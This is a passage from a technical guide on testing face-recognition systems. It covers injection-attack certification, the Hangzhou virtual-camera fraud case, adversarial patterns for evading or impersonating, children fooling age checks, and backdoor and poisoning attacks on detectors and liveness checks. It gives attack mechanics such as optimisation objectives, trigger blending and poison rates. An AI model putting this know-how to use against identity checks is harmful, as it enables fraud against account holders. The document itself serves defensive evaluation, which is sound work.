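A product can therefore reach the Basic level without anyone attacking it.

The difficulty score adds points for time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment, access to the product, access to the victim's likeness, and human supervision. The laboratory scores the attack twice, once for developing it and once for repeating it.

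Suppose a moderately skilled attacker needs three weeks to develop an attack (6 points for time and 2 for skill) and less than a day to repeat it (3 for time and 2 for skill). He uses an ordinary phone, public information and a photograph from social media, which add no points. The attack scores 13 in total, so a product that lets it through fails at both the Substantial and High levels.

Suppose an expert needs six weeks, a confidential document, custom-built equipment and a product that is not on general sale to develop an attack. Development scores 10 + 5 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 23. Repeating the attack takes the expert five days with the same equipment and some adjustment to the live system, which scores 6 + 4 + 6 + 2 = 18. The total is 41 points, so the product can pass at the Substantial level even if this attack succeeds. The laboratory records the attack as a residual risk.

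An attack's score falls as tools improve. If free software replaced the custom equipment, the second attack would lose 10 points and drop to 31, and the same product would fail. In a sponsored Biometric Update article, *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), David Yambay of the laboratory iBeta presents this as a strength because the method adapts to new technology. A buyer also has reason to ask which attacks succeeded but did not count, and whether they have since become easier.

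The draft also requires at least 300 transactions by genuine users and recommends that the system reject no more than 15% of them. According to Paravision, iBeta's liveness tests use the same generous limit.

The specification excludes presentation attacks, which ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers, and attacks at other points, such as changing a similarity score. It also excludes evaluating cryptographic hardware, so a product that relies on signed capture needs a separate test of how it stores and uses its keys. SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the Swedish edition approved in February, has the same scope and exclusions as the 2024 text. iBeta tests against a version dated 2025, so a buyer should check which edition a certificate names.

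The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, is still in development. Work began in January 2025, the first draft followed in April, and Biometric Update's article on iBeta gives 2027 as the planned publication date. The European Association for Biometrics is discussing a minimum list of routes that laboratories everywhere would recognise, which would make results easier to compare. European trust-service providers face an end-2026 deadline for injection testing, according to *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026).

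### Laboratory results so far

Two laboratories have issued statements on software from the US vendor FaceTec. Ingenium's *FaceTec 3D FaceScan Level 2 IAD (CEN High) evaluation* (2025) reports a pass at a level equivalent to CEN High on one Android phone. Only two of the 20 attack types it counts were of High difficulty. BixeLab's *Letter of Confirmation* (2025) covers Android, iOS and web versions, and describes the test as closely aligned with the European specification. However, BixeLab used only four kinds of false content, fewer than the Substantial level requires, and the result is not accredited.

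Other figures come from vendors. iProov (2026) describes an Ingenium test of its own product, and the full report is available on request. ID Tech Wire (2026) relays results from Aware, and Biometric Update's *BixeLab test shows Oz Forensics’ biometric IAD protects against deepfake fraud* relays a LinkedIn post by Oz Forensics.

| Product and laboratory | What the laboratory tried | Successful injections | Genuine attempts rejected | Who reports it |
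|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceTec, Ingenium | 4 routes, 15 kinds of content, 30 person-days (20 of active testing) | 0 | Within the 15% limit, no figure given | Laboratory |
| FaceTec, BixeLab | 48 injection attempts, 4 kinds of content, September to October 2025 | 0 | 1 of 50, passed on retry | Laboratory |
| iProov, Ingenium | At least 3 routes, 40 days | 0, no route opened | 1.3% | Vendor only |
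| Aware, BixeLab | 600 injection attempts, 4 routes, 10 kinds of content | 0 | 0% | Vendor only |
| Oz Forensics, BixeLab | Web, Android and iOS versions, May to August 2025 | 0 | 0% | Vendor only |

The zeros mean different things. Ingenium delivered 15 kinds of false content to FaceTec's system, which rejected all of them. In iProov's test, the laboratory never opened a route, so it sent no deepfakes. The ISO/IEC draft allows this, and blocking the route is a success, but the result is no evidence that iProov's system would recognise a deepfake if someone later found a way in.

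The rejection rate for genuine users is also uncertain. One rejection in 50 is 2%, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

Several other vendors have announced passes. Burt (2026) reports in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* that Idemia blocked every attack in a BixeLab assessment. Biometric Update's *Unissey levels-up biometric injection attack detection certification* reports that CLR Labs certified Unissey at the Substantial level. In November 2026, Persona announced a High-level certificate for its Android software (Persona, 2026).

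In FF News' *Keyless Anti-Inject Becomes World’s Only Certified High-Level Injection Attack Detection Solution*, Keyless describes itself as the only company with that certificate, but Persona's announcement contradicts this claim.

The Keyless and Persona certificates and Ingenium's pass for FaceTec cover Android software, so they are not evidence about the iPhone or web versions. FaceTec's website calls the Ingenium letter a "Level 5" pass, but the letter reports Ingenium's Level 2. Developers may keep their reports private, so published passes do not show how many products failed.

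### The Hangzhou case

In October 2026 Chinese media reported a case from the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court in which two people defeated a shopping platform's face check. They obtained photographs, phone numbers and identity details through a foreign social-media app, then used AI to turn the photographs into videos of the victims nodding, blinking and shaking their heads. When the platform required a live picture, a virtual-camera app on their phone sent the prepared video in place of the real camera's picture.

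The pair entered nearly 30 accounts, according to 上观新闻's *人民锐评：“AI盗脸”案暴露平台核验代差* (2026). They sold delivery addresses and shopping-cart contents, and charged money to pass identity checks for other people. The court of first instance held that they had violated many people's personal-information rights and harmed the public interest.

The matching step worked as designed, since the video showed the account holder's face. The liveness check failed because generated video could supply the movements it relied on. The platform also failed to detect or block the replaced camera, and its server accepted the result. It is less clear whether monitoring failed too, because the press reports do not include how many attempts the platform refused or whether all the logins came from one phone. Without the number of refused attempts, the 30 accounts are not enough to calculate a missed-attack rate.

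A presentation attack test could have missed the Hangzhou attack, because nobody held anything up to the lens. An injection test on a modified phone, using a virtual camera and a video made from one social-media photograph, would have revealed the weakness. iBeta places virtual cameras and emulators at the Substantial level, so a competent evaluation at that level should have included the attack. The Hangzhou case is a good reason not to accept a vendor's assurance that software virtual cameras cannot be used on smartphones, even though an example in the ISO/IEC draft states this.

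### What to test, and when the attack does not apply

Testers should cover every version customers can use, including the website, because an attacker will choose the easiest one to attack. On each version, they should try at least one fake camera and at least one way of replacing genuine images on their way to the server. They should then send a recording from an earlier session, a video made from a single photograph, a live face swap and, where customers can open new accounts, a fully generated face.

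If the defences block every route, the reviewer should ask the developer to open one in a test copy so that the testers can measure how well the system recognises false content. The reviewer should record these results separately because they describe the second line of defence, not the product as customers use it. The testers should also attack many test accounts from one device to see when the server reacts, and try the live swap on any video call that customers reach after a failed check. The record should list the routes tried, the content that reached the system, and the number of genuine users the system rejected at the same settings.

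This kind of injection does not apply to a fixed camera on a closed network, such as one above a station entrance, because passers-by do not supply the camera and cannot install software on it. To insert false video, someone would have to reach the cable, replace the camera, break into the network or have help from an insider. The reviewer should replace the phone tests with a conventional intrusion test, which covers physical access to cameras and cables, default passwords, suppliers' remote connections, and whether the server verifies which camera sent each stream. The reviewer should also check that the network really is closed. The European Association for Biometrics warns that border systems, although harder to fool with masks, may become more exposed to injection as they rely more on digital transmission.

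## Can a person avoid detection or be misread by changing how they look?

A person can avoid detection or be misread by changing how they look, often without technical skill. Covering most of the face leaves a recogniser little to compare, and in one test, simulated stubble made age-estimation models pass a fifth of the children they had correctly refused without it. Being mistaken for a specific person is harder. Computer-designed patterns meant to fool a recogniser often work in simulation but much less often on real faces, at least against the better models.

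### Ordinary evasion

Kilany and Mahfouz list head angle, lighting, expression, ageing and obstructions as everyday changes that still limit face verification. These changes interfere with different steps. A scarf worn with sunglasses may prevent the detector from finding a face. A face turned to the side reaches the matcher, but its template describes a profile, while the enrolled photograph shows the face from the front. Hard side light casts shadows that change the apparent shape of the nose and cheeks, and the colours in heavy make-up can have the same effect.

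Avoiding a match by changing how they look helps a gambler at a casino door, because a failed match raises no alarm, but it doesn't help a bank customer, because the app refuses anyone it can't match. To notice the gambler, the operator has to count the people whose faces the camera couldn't use and send someone to look. Liveness software may not help much, since even the best algorithm in NIST's 2023 test missed 62% of attempts at one type of concealment.

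Recognition models remain fairly accurate when a face has decoration that was not designed to fool them. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) painted a random geometric pattern on the faces of 20 volunteers and tested ten models. Average accuracy at matching two photographs of the same person fell from 99.5% without paint to 94.9% with it. The researchers concede that covering the face would usually give better anonymity.

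### How a computed change works

An adversarial example uses a computed pattern instead of a random one. Most recognisers compare templates by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two templates point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The invented figures below show, at two thresholds, whether a gambler could avoid being recognised and whether a fraudster could be accepted.

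| Face shown to the camera | Compared with | Similarity | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler, unaltered | His watchlist template | 0.62 | Match | Match |
| Gambler, random paint | His watchlist template | 0.55 | Match | Match |
| Gambler, computed pattern | His watchlist template | 0.45 | Match | No match |
| Fraudster, unaltered | Customer's template | 0.08 | No match | No match |
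| Fraudster, computed pattern | Customer's template | 0.43 | Match | No match |

Raising the threshold from 0.40 to 0.50 stops the fraudster but lets the gambler through. Several of the painted volunteers said they could not unlock their own phones. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect this was because phones use strict thresholds.

In 2021 Tong, Chen and colleagues, in *FACESEC*, wrote both attacks as optimisation problems. As before, F computes a template, s is the similarity and τ the threshold. The attacker starts from an image x and looks for a change δ:

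- To avoid recognition, he minimises s(F(x + M·δ), t), where t is his own stored template, and succeeds if the result is below τ.
- To impersonate someone, he maximises s(F(x + M·δ), t′), where t′ is the victim's template, and succeeds if the result is at least τ.

In both cases the size of δ must stay within a limit, ε. The mask M contains ones where the attacker may change the image and zeros elsewhere. To keep the change too faint to notice, Tong and colleagues let M cover the whole image and let each colour value shift by at most 8 steps out of 255. For glasses, stickers and face masks, they confined M to the accessory and allowed any colour.

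Faint changes can work because their effects add up. An image 112 pixels square, with three colour values per pixel, contains 37,632 values. Suppose that changing any one of them by a single step changes the similarity by 0.00001. If the attacker moves every value in the direction that lowers the similarity, it falls by about 0.38, which takes the gambler's score from 0.62 to 0.24. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the similarity by only 0.002. Real networks do not respond linearly, so attack programs take small steps and recalculate the best direction after each one.

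### What the attacker needs to know

A white-box attacker can calculate those directions from the model itself. A black-box attacker can query the system many times and learn from its outputs. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual number of queries at 10,000 to a million, although Kim and colleagues needed only 100 where a service revealed its similarity scores. Alternatively, the attacker can make a transfer attack, which requires no queries. He computes the change on a surrogate, a model he owns, and hopes that it also fools the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to rely on similar features.

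Tong and colleagues measured how much inside knowledge helps. They attacked five models under four assumptions about what the attacker knew, using 100 test photographs, and counted how often a person avoided recognition. These are the results for ArcFace101, which was among the more robust of the five:

| What the attacker knows | Faint change to whole image | Glasses frame | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|
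| Neither training data nor model design | 81% | 3% | 26% |
| Training data | 78% | 3% | 36% |
| Model design | 86% | 26% | 54% |
| Both | 96% | 98% | 99% |

Knowing the design helped attackers more than knowing the training data, so a vendor that builds on a well-known public model makes attacks easier. A reviewer must also ask what the testers knew, because the same glasses in the table succeed 3% or 98% of the time depending on that knowledge.

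These models could recognise only people who were in their training data. Most deployed systems must also recognise people who enrol later. Against two older models that can do this, glasses computed without inside knowledge succeeded 54% and 79% of the time. Tong and colleagues also computed single patterns for groups of 20 people to share. Shared face masks worked 56% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, so one design could serve many buyers. However, all the accessories were drawn digitally on photographs rather than worn.

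### From simulation to real faces

A worn pattern has to keep working as the wearer moves and the lighting changes. Suppose the match threshold is a similarity of 0.40. One pattern lowers the similarity to 0.30 from the front, but only to 0.52 at an angle and 0.47 in dim light. Another lowers it to 0.37, 0.38 and 0.39. The second is better for the attacker because it stays below the threshold in all three conditions. Attack designers therefore minimise the average similarity over many simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions. They also have to use coarse patterns on cloth, which cannot carry fine detail. The masks in *FACESEC*, for example, used a grid of 16 by 8 colours.

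The classic physical demonstration dates from 2016, when Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that made recognition models miss the wearer or take him for someone else. Researchers have since attacked newer models and some commercial products:

- *Printed patches.* *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a patch, built without access to the model's internals, that worked in real video. In most cases the wearer's face scored as more similar to unrelated people than to himself. The patch also deceived a second model.
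- *Phone screens.* *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) demonstrates patterns on a smartphone display that let the user avoid recognition by commercial cameras. It also notes that physical tests rarely include closed commercial cameras.
- *3D-printed surfaces.* According to the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026), a printed relief worn on the face evaded four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. The survey finds flat accessories less effective against commercial products, partly because liveness checks can detect them.
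- *Optical illusions.* *Ghost Attack* adapts Pepper's ghost, a Victorian stage trick that uses a reflection to place one image over another. The apparatus stands between the face and the camera. It fooled five open-source recognition models while also passing checks for spoofing and for blended faces, though with varying success.

The face-paint study gives the clearest measure of the gap between simulation and reality. Borsukiewicz and colleagues optimised patterns of stripes and chevrons on public models, then used an image generator to paint them onto 92 photographs. The most effective pattern reduced the ten models' average accuracy to 26%. When the researchers painted the same pattern on the volunteers, accuracy was 80%, so most of the simulated effect disappeared. A random pattern had left accuracy at 95%, so the design mattered more than the paint itself.

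The models' ranking also differed between the simulation and the test on real faces. IResNet100 was the third easiest to fool in the simulation, with 12% accuracy, and the second hardest on real faces, with 95%. The researchers conclude that the simulation generally ranks models correctly, but this example suggests that a buyer should not choose between products on simulated results alone. The real-face figures also don't measure performance on a street camera, because the 1,120 photographs were sharp and evenly lit, which made the attacker's task harder.

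### Test suites and competitions

Running a full attack on every new version of a system takes time and skill. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) offers a quicker substitute called RobFace, a fixed set of altered images that a tester only has to run through the system.

Zhang and Sun define robustness as the probability that no image within a permitted distance of a test image changes the system's answer. Testers cannot check every such image, so they normally use an attack program to search for one that changes the answer. RobFace instead uses images selected in advance. For glasses, Zhang and Sun began with 6,000 pairs of photographs, generated about 100 altered versions of each, and kept the 2,334 cases that best reproduced the results of full attacks on five recognisers. They did the same for seven other changes, including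 masks, lighting, pose and age.

Across nine recognisers, RobFace scores had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.99 with the results of full attacks, and the suite ran more than 200 times faster. This high correlation means that the suite ranks systems well, but its scores can still differ from the true success rates, as they visibly did for lighting. RobFace is therefore better suited to checking whether an update weakened a product than to estimating how often an attack will work. A single robustness score could also hide weaknesses, as one recogniser was among the best at handling changes of pose but the worst at handling glasses.

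Developers can also train their systems on the images in a public test suite. When Zhang and Sun did this with one recogniser, its score for glasses rose from 0 to 0.98, but it scored only 0.52 on a newly selected set of images. The training had improved the recogniser, but only by about half as much as the public score indicated.

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition whose organisers kept the test images private. In the detection track, software had to tell altered images from clean ones. In the resilience track, it had to recognise people correctly despite the alterations. The organisers made 44,000 attempts to avoid recognition and 220,000 impersonation attempts, using a surrogate model that was not among the entries to compute the adversarial changes.

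The winning detector, from the University of Bologna, accepted 0.19% of altered images and wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean ones. A second version accepted only 0.16% of altered images but flagged 17% of clean ones, which would be too many for a busy gate. Another entry flagged no images at all, so it raised no false alarms but accepted every altered image.

The resilience results were worse. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against Team-Roma, the winner, and against the better entry from Gradient Ascent, the runner-up.

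| Change to the image | Attacker's goal | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed noise, tuned at several image scales | Impersonation | 6% | 11% |
| Computed noise, tuned at several image scales | Avoid recognition | 14% | 21% |
| Computed noise in small patches | Impersonation | 20% | 14% |
| Computed noise in small patches | Avoid recognition | 41% | 28% |
| Grid of black lines | Avoid recognition | 71% | 73% |
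| Corrupted pixel values | Avoid recognition | 82% | 99.95% |

The crudest changes were the most effective. Both finalists had prepared for computed noise, so Team-Roma blurred each image slightly and Gradient Ascent ran it through restoration software. Neither method can recover the parts of a face hidden by black lines. Tremoço and colleagues also conclude that avoiding recognition is easier than impersonation. That holds for the three best entries, but the fourth and weakest was slightly more vulnerable to impersonation than to avoidance.

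Biometric Update's *Youverse-run challenge shows biometrics vulnerable to certain low-tech attacks* (2025) overstates the result by presenting it as a weakness in "many systems". The entries were research software, and the winner had an error rate of 4.1% even on clean images. The organisers also altered image files, so an attacker would need to inject the altered images or find a physical equivalent, such as a veil with a coarse pattern. The competition does show that a system can resist sophisticated noise and still fail on a change that was not included in its training.

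### Looking older, alert or calm

An age check computes an estimate f(x) and passes the person if f(x) ≥ τ, where the threshold τ is an age. An attacker therefore only has to add features that the model associates with being older. For example, a child can draw on facial hair, which is a reasonable clue to adulthood in ordinary photographs.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, tested whether changes in appearance could get children past seven publicly available models with an age limit of 13. They digitally drew simple stubble, moustaches, lipstick and eye make-up on photographs of younger children, and also made realistic versions with an image generator. For each change, they calculated a flip rate, which is the share of children the model had correctly refused but then passed after the change.

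| Change | Average flip rate, simple drawing | Average flip rate, realistic image |
|---|---|---|
| Stubble or beard | 20.8% | 36.3% |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | 8.8% |
| Eye make-up | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| Moustache | 2.5% | 15.7% |

Models differed far more than the averages show. Simple stubble flipped 61% of the worst model's results on two of the three sets of photographs, and between 0.2% and 7% of the best model's. A model's ordinary accuracy did not predict how well it resisted such changes. Two models had average errors of 3.2 and 3.3 years, yet on one set stubble flipped 7% of the first model's results and 37% of the second's.

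Flip rates also leave out the children who pass without any disguise. The models passed about 12% of underage children on unaltered photographs and about 29% with simple stubble. A higher age limit would catch some of these children. Stubble added 2.9 years to the average estimate, so a child whose estimated age is normally 11 would pass a limit of 13 but not 15. The higher limit would also reject many genuine 13- and 14-year-olds, and it would not be enough for the worst model, whose estimates rose by about seven to nine years.

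Averaged over the models, stubble flipped 24% of results for Indian and Black children and 14% for East Asian children. Girls had slightly higher flip rates than boys for every change. A reviewer who tests only one group could therefore underestimate the problem.

Sarridis and colleagues did not test real make-up on real children, or the extra signals that a platform may use, such as account activity. Reports from families fill part of this gap. In a survey of 1,270 UK children and their parents by the online-safety group Internet Matters, one mother said that her 12-year-old son had drawn on a moustache and passed as 15 (Euronews, 2026). Children interviewed for *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026) described trying make-up, costumes and lighting, and asking an older relative to take the check. Changes to the estimator cannot stop a relative from taking the check, because the face is real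 and the age estimate may be correct. The service has to confirm that the person who passed is the person using the account.

These accounts do not provide a success rate. A third of the children in the survey said they had recently bypassed an age check, but the AVP Association's *Response to Internet Matters report* points out that the most common method, reported by 13% of children, was giving a false date of birth. The association represents age-verification companies and has an interest in the conclusion, but it is right to distinguish this method from fooling a camera.

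According to *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), driver monitors infer distraction mainly from where the driver is looking, and drowsiness from frequent blinking, long eye closure, yawning and nodding. The detector in *Real-Time Sleepiness Detection for Driver State Monitoring System* (2025) uses only eye closure to keep the computation light, so it would classify a tired driver who keeps his eyes open as alert. Dark glasses may prevent a system from finding the eyes at all. It should then report the driver's state as unknown, instead of treating the absence of closed eyes as a sign of alertness.

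Most research on these monitors studies drivers who are not trying to hide their condition, so a fleet operator cannot infer from a good detection rate how the monitor performs when a driver hides their condition to stay on the road. Emotion estimators have a more basic weakness because they classify expressions, which people can fake. If a nervous applicant smiles on purpose, the software may label the smile correctly and the employer may still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

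### Defences, and attackers who know about them

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model during training and teach it the right answer for each altered image. Kilany and Mahfouz note that this takes longer than ordinary training and often leaves the model open to other kinds of attack. Tong and colleagues found such weaknesses after retraining five recognisers to withstand rectangular patches on the face. One retrained model resisted glasses and stickers more than 70% of the time but remained very vulnerable to patterned masks. Against another, the success rate of masks fell from 100% to 24%, but glasses and stickers still succeeded much more often than masks.

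As a remedy for age estimation, Sarridis and colleagues trained a small additional classifier on top of each model, with altered pictures making up only 1% of the underage examples. For the weakest model, the best training method cut the flip rate for stubble to 3.7%. But they used the same four drawn changes in training and testing, so the result doesn't show how the classifier would handle a wig, or even a different style of beard.

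Input checks are meant to detect an altered image or clean it before recognition. They leave the recogniser unchanged, so an operator can add them to an existing product. The near-infrared and depth sensors used to detect photographs and screens can also help, because a disguise then has to work against both the ordinary camera and the added sensor. Paint that misleads an ordinary camera may look different in near-infrared light. A depth sensor can reveal a printed relief, but it is little use against flat paint, which leaves the shape of the face unchanged.

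Human reviewers easily notice chevrons on a cheek, but only if someone asks them to look. An impersonator triggers a match, which a clerk can check against the photograph on file, but a person who evades a watchlist triggers no alert, so reviewers have nothing to check. Human review therefore protects a bank against impersonation better than it protects a station entrance against evasion, unless staff also watch the live video or inspect a sample of the people the system let pass.

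All these defences need testing with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence. Team-Roma's blur removed much of the effect of the noise, which the organisers had computed without allowing for blurring. An attacker who knew about the blur would include it in the calculation, minimising s(F(B(x + δ)), t), where B is the blurring step, to find a pattern that survives it. The competition's 6% and 14% success rates come from an attack that did not account for the blur. Tong and colleagues report that adaptive attacks have broken many published defences against digital alterations. If a vendor keeps the defence secret from the tester, the test only measures protection against attackers who don't know about it, and a former employee or a patient attacker may learn the secret.

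### Do these attacks happen outside the laboratory?

Sceptics argue that laboratory attacks are a poor guide to real threats because few people have reason to compute a pattern to fool the software when easier methods exist. A fraudster can buy a stolen photograph, a protester can wear a scarf, and a child can lie about her birthday. The face-paint study also supports the sceptics, since its best pattern left four of the ten models with accuracy of 94% or more.

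The argument applies strongly to computed patterns but only weakly to evasion in general. People who work in the face recognition industry told Cao and colleagues that they considered cheap, visible attacks more threatening than sophisticated, invisible ones. An attacker at an unattended door doesn't need to hide a strange appearance, because nobody is there to notice it. The children's disguises fit the respondents' view.

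A lack of reported incidents is also poor evidence when the attacker's goal is to avoid recognition. A casino that fails to recognise a banned gambler may never find out, whereas a defrauded customer complains about missing money. Computed attacks are becoming easier to use. *From Pixels to Reality* describes a web page where participants upload a photograph and receive personalised patterns. An assessor with a limited budget should therefore start with hats, make-up and lighting, and test computed patterns where a successful attack would be worth the effort.

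### Planning the tests

To test a watchlist camera, volunteers whose faces are in the gallery should walk past it in their usual clothes, then with hats, glasses, masks and heavy make-up, with heads lowered, and in the site's best and worst light. Testers should compare each volunteer's altered passes with the same person's unaltered ones. If the system recognises a volunteer in 19 of 20 unaltered passes and 11 of 20 disguised ones, the disguise has reduced the number of matches by eight. Testers who try a computed pattern should also try a random one of similar size and colour, as Borsukiewicz and colleagues did, to separate the effect of the computed design from the effect of the paint itself.

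Verification systems also need impersonation tests. Testers should compute patterns on several public models and try them on the product to estimate what an outsider can do today. They should then repeat the attack with full access to the vendor's model and a description of its defences, to estimate what an attacker could do after a leak. Patterns that succeed digitally should be tested on real faces or accessories before testers report a success rate for the camera. Repeated tests of new versions should use a private or freshly generated set of images so that developers can't train on the test set.

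To test an age check, the tester should recruit volunteers just below the age limit from all the groups who will use the service, with parental consent for any who are children. The volunteers should take the check with and without ordinary cosmetics, false facial hair and changes of lighting. A drowsiness monitor is safer to test in a simulator or a parked vehicle, where rested volunteers can act out eye closure and nodding, then repeat them in dark glasses, a low cap and a face covering. The tester should record "alert", "drowsy" and "cannot tell" separately, and check what the vehicle does after a long run of "cannot tell".

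## Can the training data or the enrolled faces be corrupted?

An attacker can corrupt both the enrolled faces and the training data, but the two attacks require very different access. Anyone with a phone app and an accomplice can blend two faces into one passport photograph, and border officials have caught people doing it. Planting a hidden rule in a recognition model requires access to the supplier's training data, and the studies described below show this only in the laboratory.

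Corruption can enter a deployed system in three places.

| Point of entry | Who can reach it | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and bought-in models | Dataset suppliers, labelling contractors, cloud training services, publishers of ready-made models, the vendor's staff | A model that fails on cue for every customer who uses it |
| Enrolled gallery | Applicants who supply their own photographs, enrolment clerks, database administrators | A record that matches the wrong person |
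| Templates that update themselves | Anyone who can use the camera repeatedly, such as a colleague or relative | Lasting access to one person's account |

A bank that buys a face analysis system controls its own gallery of enrolled faces but seldom sees the training data. The vendor may not have seen all of that data either, if it built on a model that someone else trained. An official who adds a person to a watchlist without authority also corrupts the gallery, but this is misuse rather than a technical attack.

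### How a backdoor forms

A contractor who prepares training photographs could plant a backdoor by pasting a trigger, such as a small square with a random pattern, onto photographs of many different people and relabeling them all as one person, number 4071. If x is a photograph, T the trigger, M a mask that marks where the trigger goes, and α the trigger's opacity, the altered photograph is (1 − αM)·x + αM·T. At α = 1 the trigger hides whatever is beneath it, and at α = 0.3 it is a faint overlay.

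Training adjusts the model so that photographs with the same label produce similar templates. The people now labelled 4071 have different faces, so the square predicts the label but their facial features do not. The model therefore learns to give any face with the square a similar template. It still learns ordinary facial features from the other photographs, which have no square.

To use the backdoor, an accomplice with a legitimate account enrols with the trigger in view. The system then produces a similar template for anyone who shows the same trigger, and matches them to the accomplice. A backdoor attacker creates the weakness in advance and can choose a trigger that is easy to carry, whereas an adversarial example exploits weaknesses that the model already has.

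Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal a backdoor because the test photographs do not contain its trigger. Even if five in 100,000 comparisons included the trigger and all five gave the wrong result, the error rate would rise by only 0.005 percentage points.

### Does a backdoor survive the whole chain?

A trigger that fools one model might not work after cropping, rotation and a liveness check. In *SoK*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) tested this on 20 complete chains built from two face detectors, two liveness checks and five template models. They ran 15 attack scenarios, with at most one corrupted component in each chain.

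When tested in isolation, the detectors, liveness checks and template models were all easy to corrupt. Attacks on the detectors succeeded up to 99.6% of the time, and the corrupted liveness checks accepted at least 99.9% of fakes that carried the trigger. The corrupted template models matched different people who showed the trigger in up to 100% of comparisons. Performance on ordinary images hardly changed. For example, one liveness check had an error rate of 2.8% before the attack and between 2.0% and 3.4% after it, depending on the trigger.

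Le Roux and colleagues calculated the rate for the whole chain by multiplying three rates: how often the detector finds the triggered face, how often the liveness check passes it, and how often two different people with the trigger then match. These results are for one of the 20 chains. The "wave" is a pattern of stripes laid over the face or, in the false-face attack, over a small square.

| Corrupted component | Trigger | Found by detector | Passed as live | Different people match | Whole chain |
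|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, misplaced landmarks | Strong wave | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Detector, misplaced landmarks | Faint wave | 99.5% | 60.0% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Detector, false face | Strong wave | 99.9% | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% |
| Liveness check | Strong wave | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Liveness check | Small patch | 99.3% | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Template model | Strong wave | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
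| Template model | Small patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |

The most successful attack corrupted the detector and left the template model unchanged. The detector put the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places, so the software rotated the face incorrectly before passing it on. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that the later models fail because they were not trained on faces distorted in this way. A vendor who audits only the recogniser would therefore miss the corrupted detector.

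The 1.2% figure for a corrupted liveness check understates the danger to a bank because it counts only cases where one person matches a different person. A fraudster could instead hold up a photograph of the customer with the trigger added. The photograph would match the customer's template because it shows her face, so his chance of success is closer to the 43.3% that pass as live.

The whole-chain figures also warrant caution, because the published results list the uncorrupted liveness check as rejecting 96% of ordinary live faces in this chain. Unless that is a misprint, no operator could use such a chain, and the figures show only that a backdoor can survive all the steps, not how often it would in a working product.

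Tests with real objects gave mixed results. Printed patterns that the detector mistook for faces got through the chain more than 95% of the time. The misplaced landmarks flickered between right and wrong positions, and the researchers did not calculate a success rate. In a third test, they trained a template model to respond to a beige sticky note held in the hand. Among ten volunteers, the note worked about 70% of the time when both pictures came from the same day but only about 20% when they came from different days. The accomplice would usually enrol some time before the attack, so 20% is the more realistic figure. The note stopped working when two of its sides were covered or it was crossed out with a pen.

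The attacker needs few poisoned photographs. With the patch trigger, the attack almost always succeeded on one template model when 0.05% of the photographs were poisoned, or 500 in a million. At 0.01% it failed. Each training batch held 1,024 photographs, so at the lower share only about one batch in ten contained a poisoned one, and the model seems to have forgotten the trigger between those batches.

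An attacker would prefer a backdoor that needs no accomplice, in which a face with the trigger matches many people who enrolled normally. Le Roux and colleagues also tried this, and its success rate on the template models alone was at most 15.2%.

### Poisoning a liveness check without visible traces

Le Roux and colleagues corrupted the liveness checks by altering 10% of the training data, adding triggers to fake faces and relabelling them as live. A careful auditor could notice a picture of a screen labelled "live". *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki, 2025) describes an attack that avoids this risk by leaving the labels correct.

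The attack used one fake, a recording of a face on a screen, as its trigger. An image-hiding network embedded features of that fake in photographs of live people, with barely visible changes around the eyes and mouth. The altered photographs replaced unaltered ones of live people in the training set, so the number of images in each category stayed the same. The liveness check learned from the altered photographs to associate the features of the chosen fake with living people.

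The table shows the results for two liveness checks, STDN and PatchNet. The average error is the mean of the missed-attack and false-alarm rates.

| Liveness check and test | Poisoned share | Average error before | Average error after | Chosen fake accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STDN, trained on prints and tested on screens | 50% | 12.7% | 19.1% | 100% |
| PatchNet, varied poses and expressions | 60% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 100% |
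| PatchNet, unfamiliar cameras | 80% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 43% |

In two of the three cases the average error fell slightly, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the poisoning. In the first case the error rose by half, which a developer might notice. But a developer who bought the poisoned dataset would have no clean version for comparison and might conclude that the task was hard.

The poisoned shares are very large. They are apparently shares of the live photographs, since the attacker replaces those. Someone who slips a few pictures into a public collection could not reach 50%, but the company that supplies the collection could. The attack also makes the system vulnerable only to one chosen fake, not to fakes in general.

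### Templates that learn from the attacker

People age, grow beards and change their glasses, so some systems add a new template after each successful use. *Biometric Backdoors* (2019) compares this to how Apple's Face ID updates, and shows how an attacker could exploit it without directly accessing the database or the training data.

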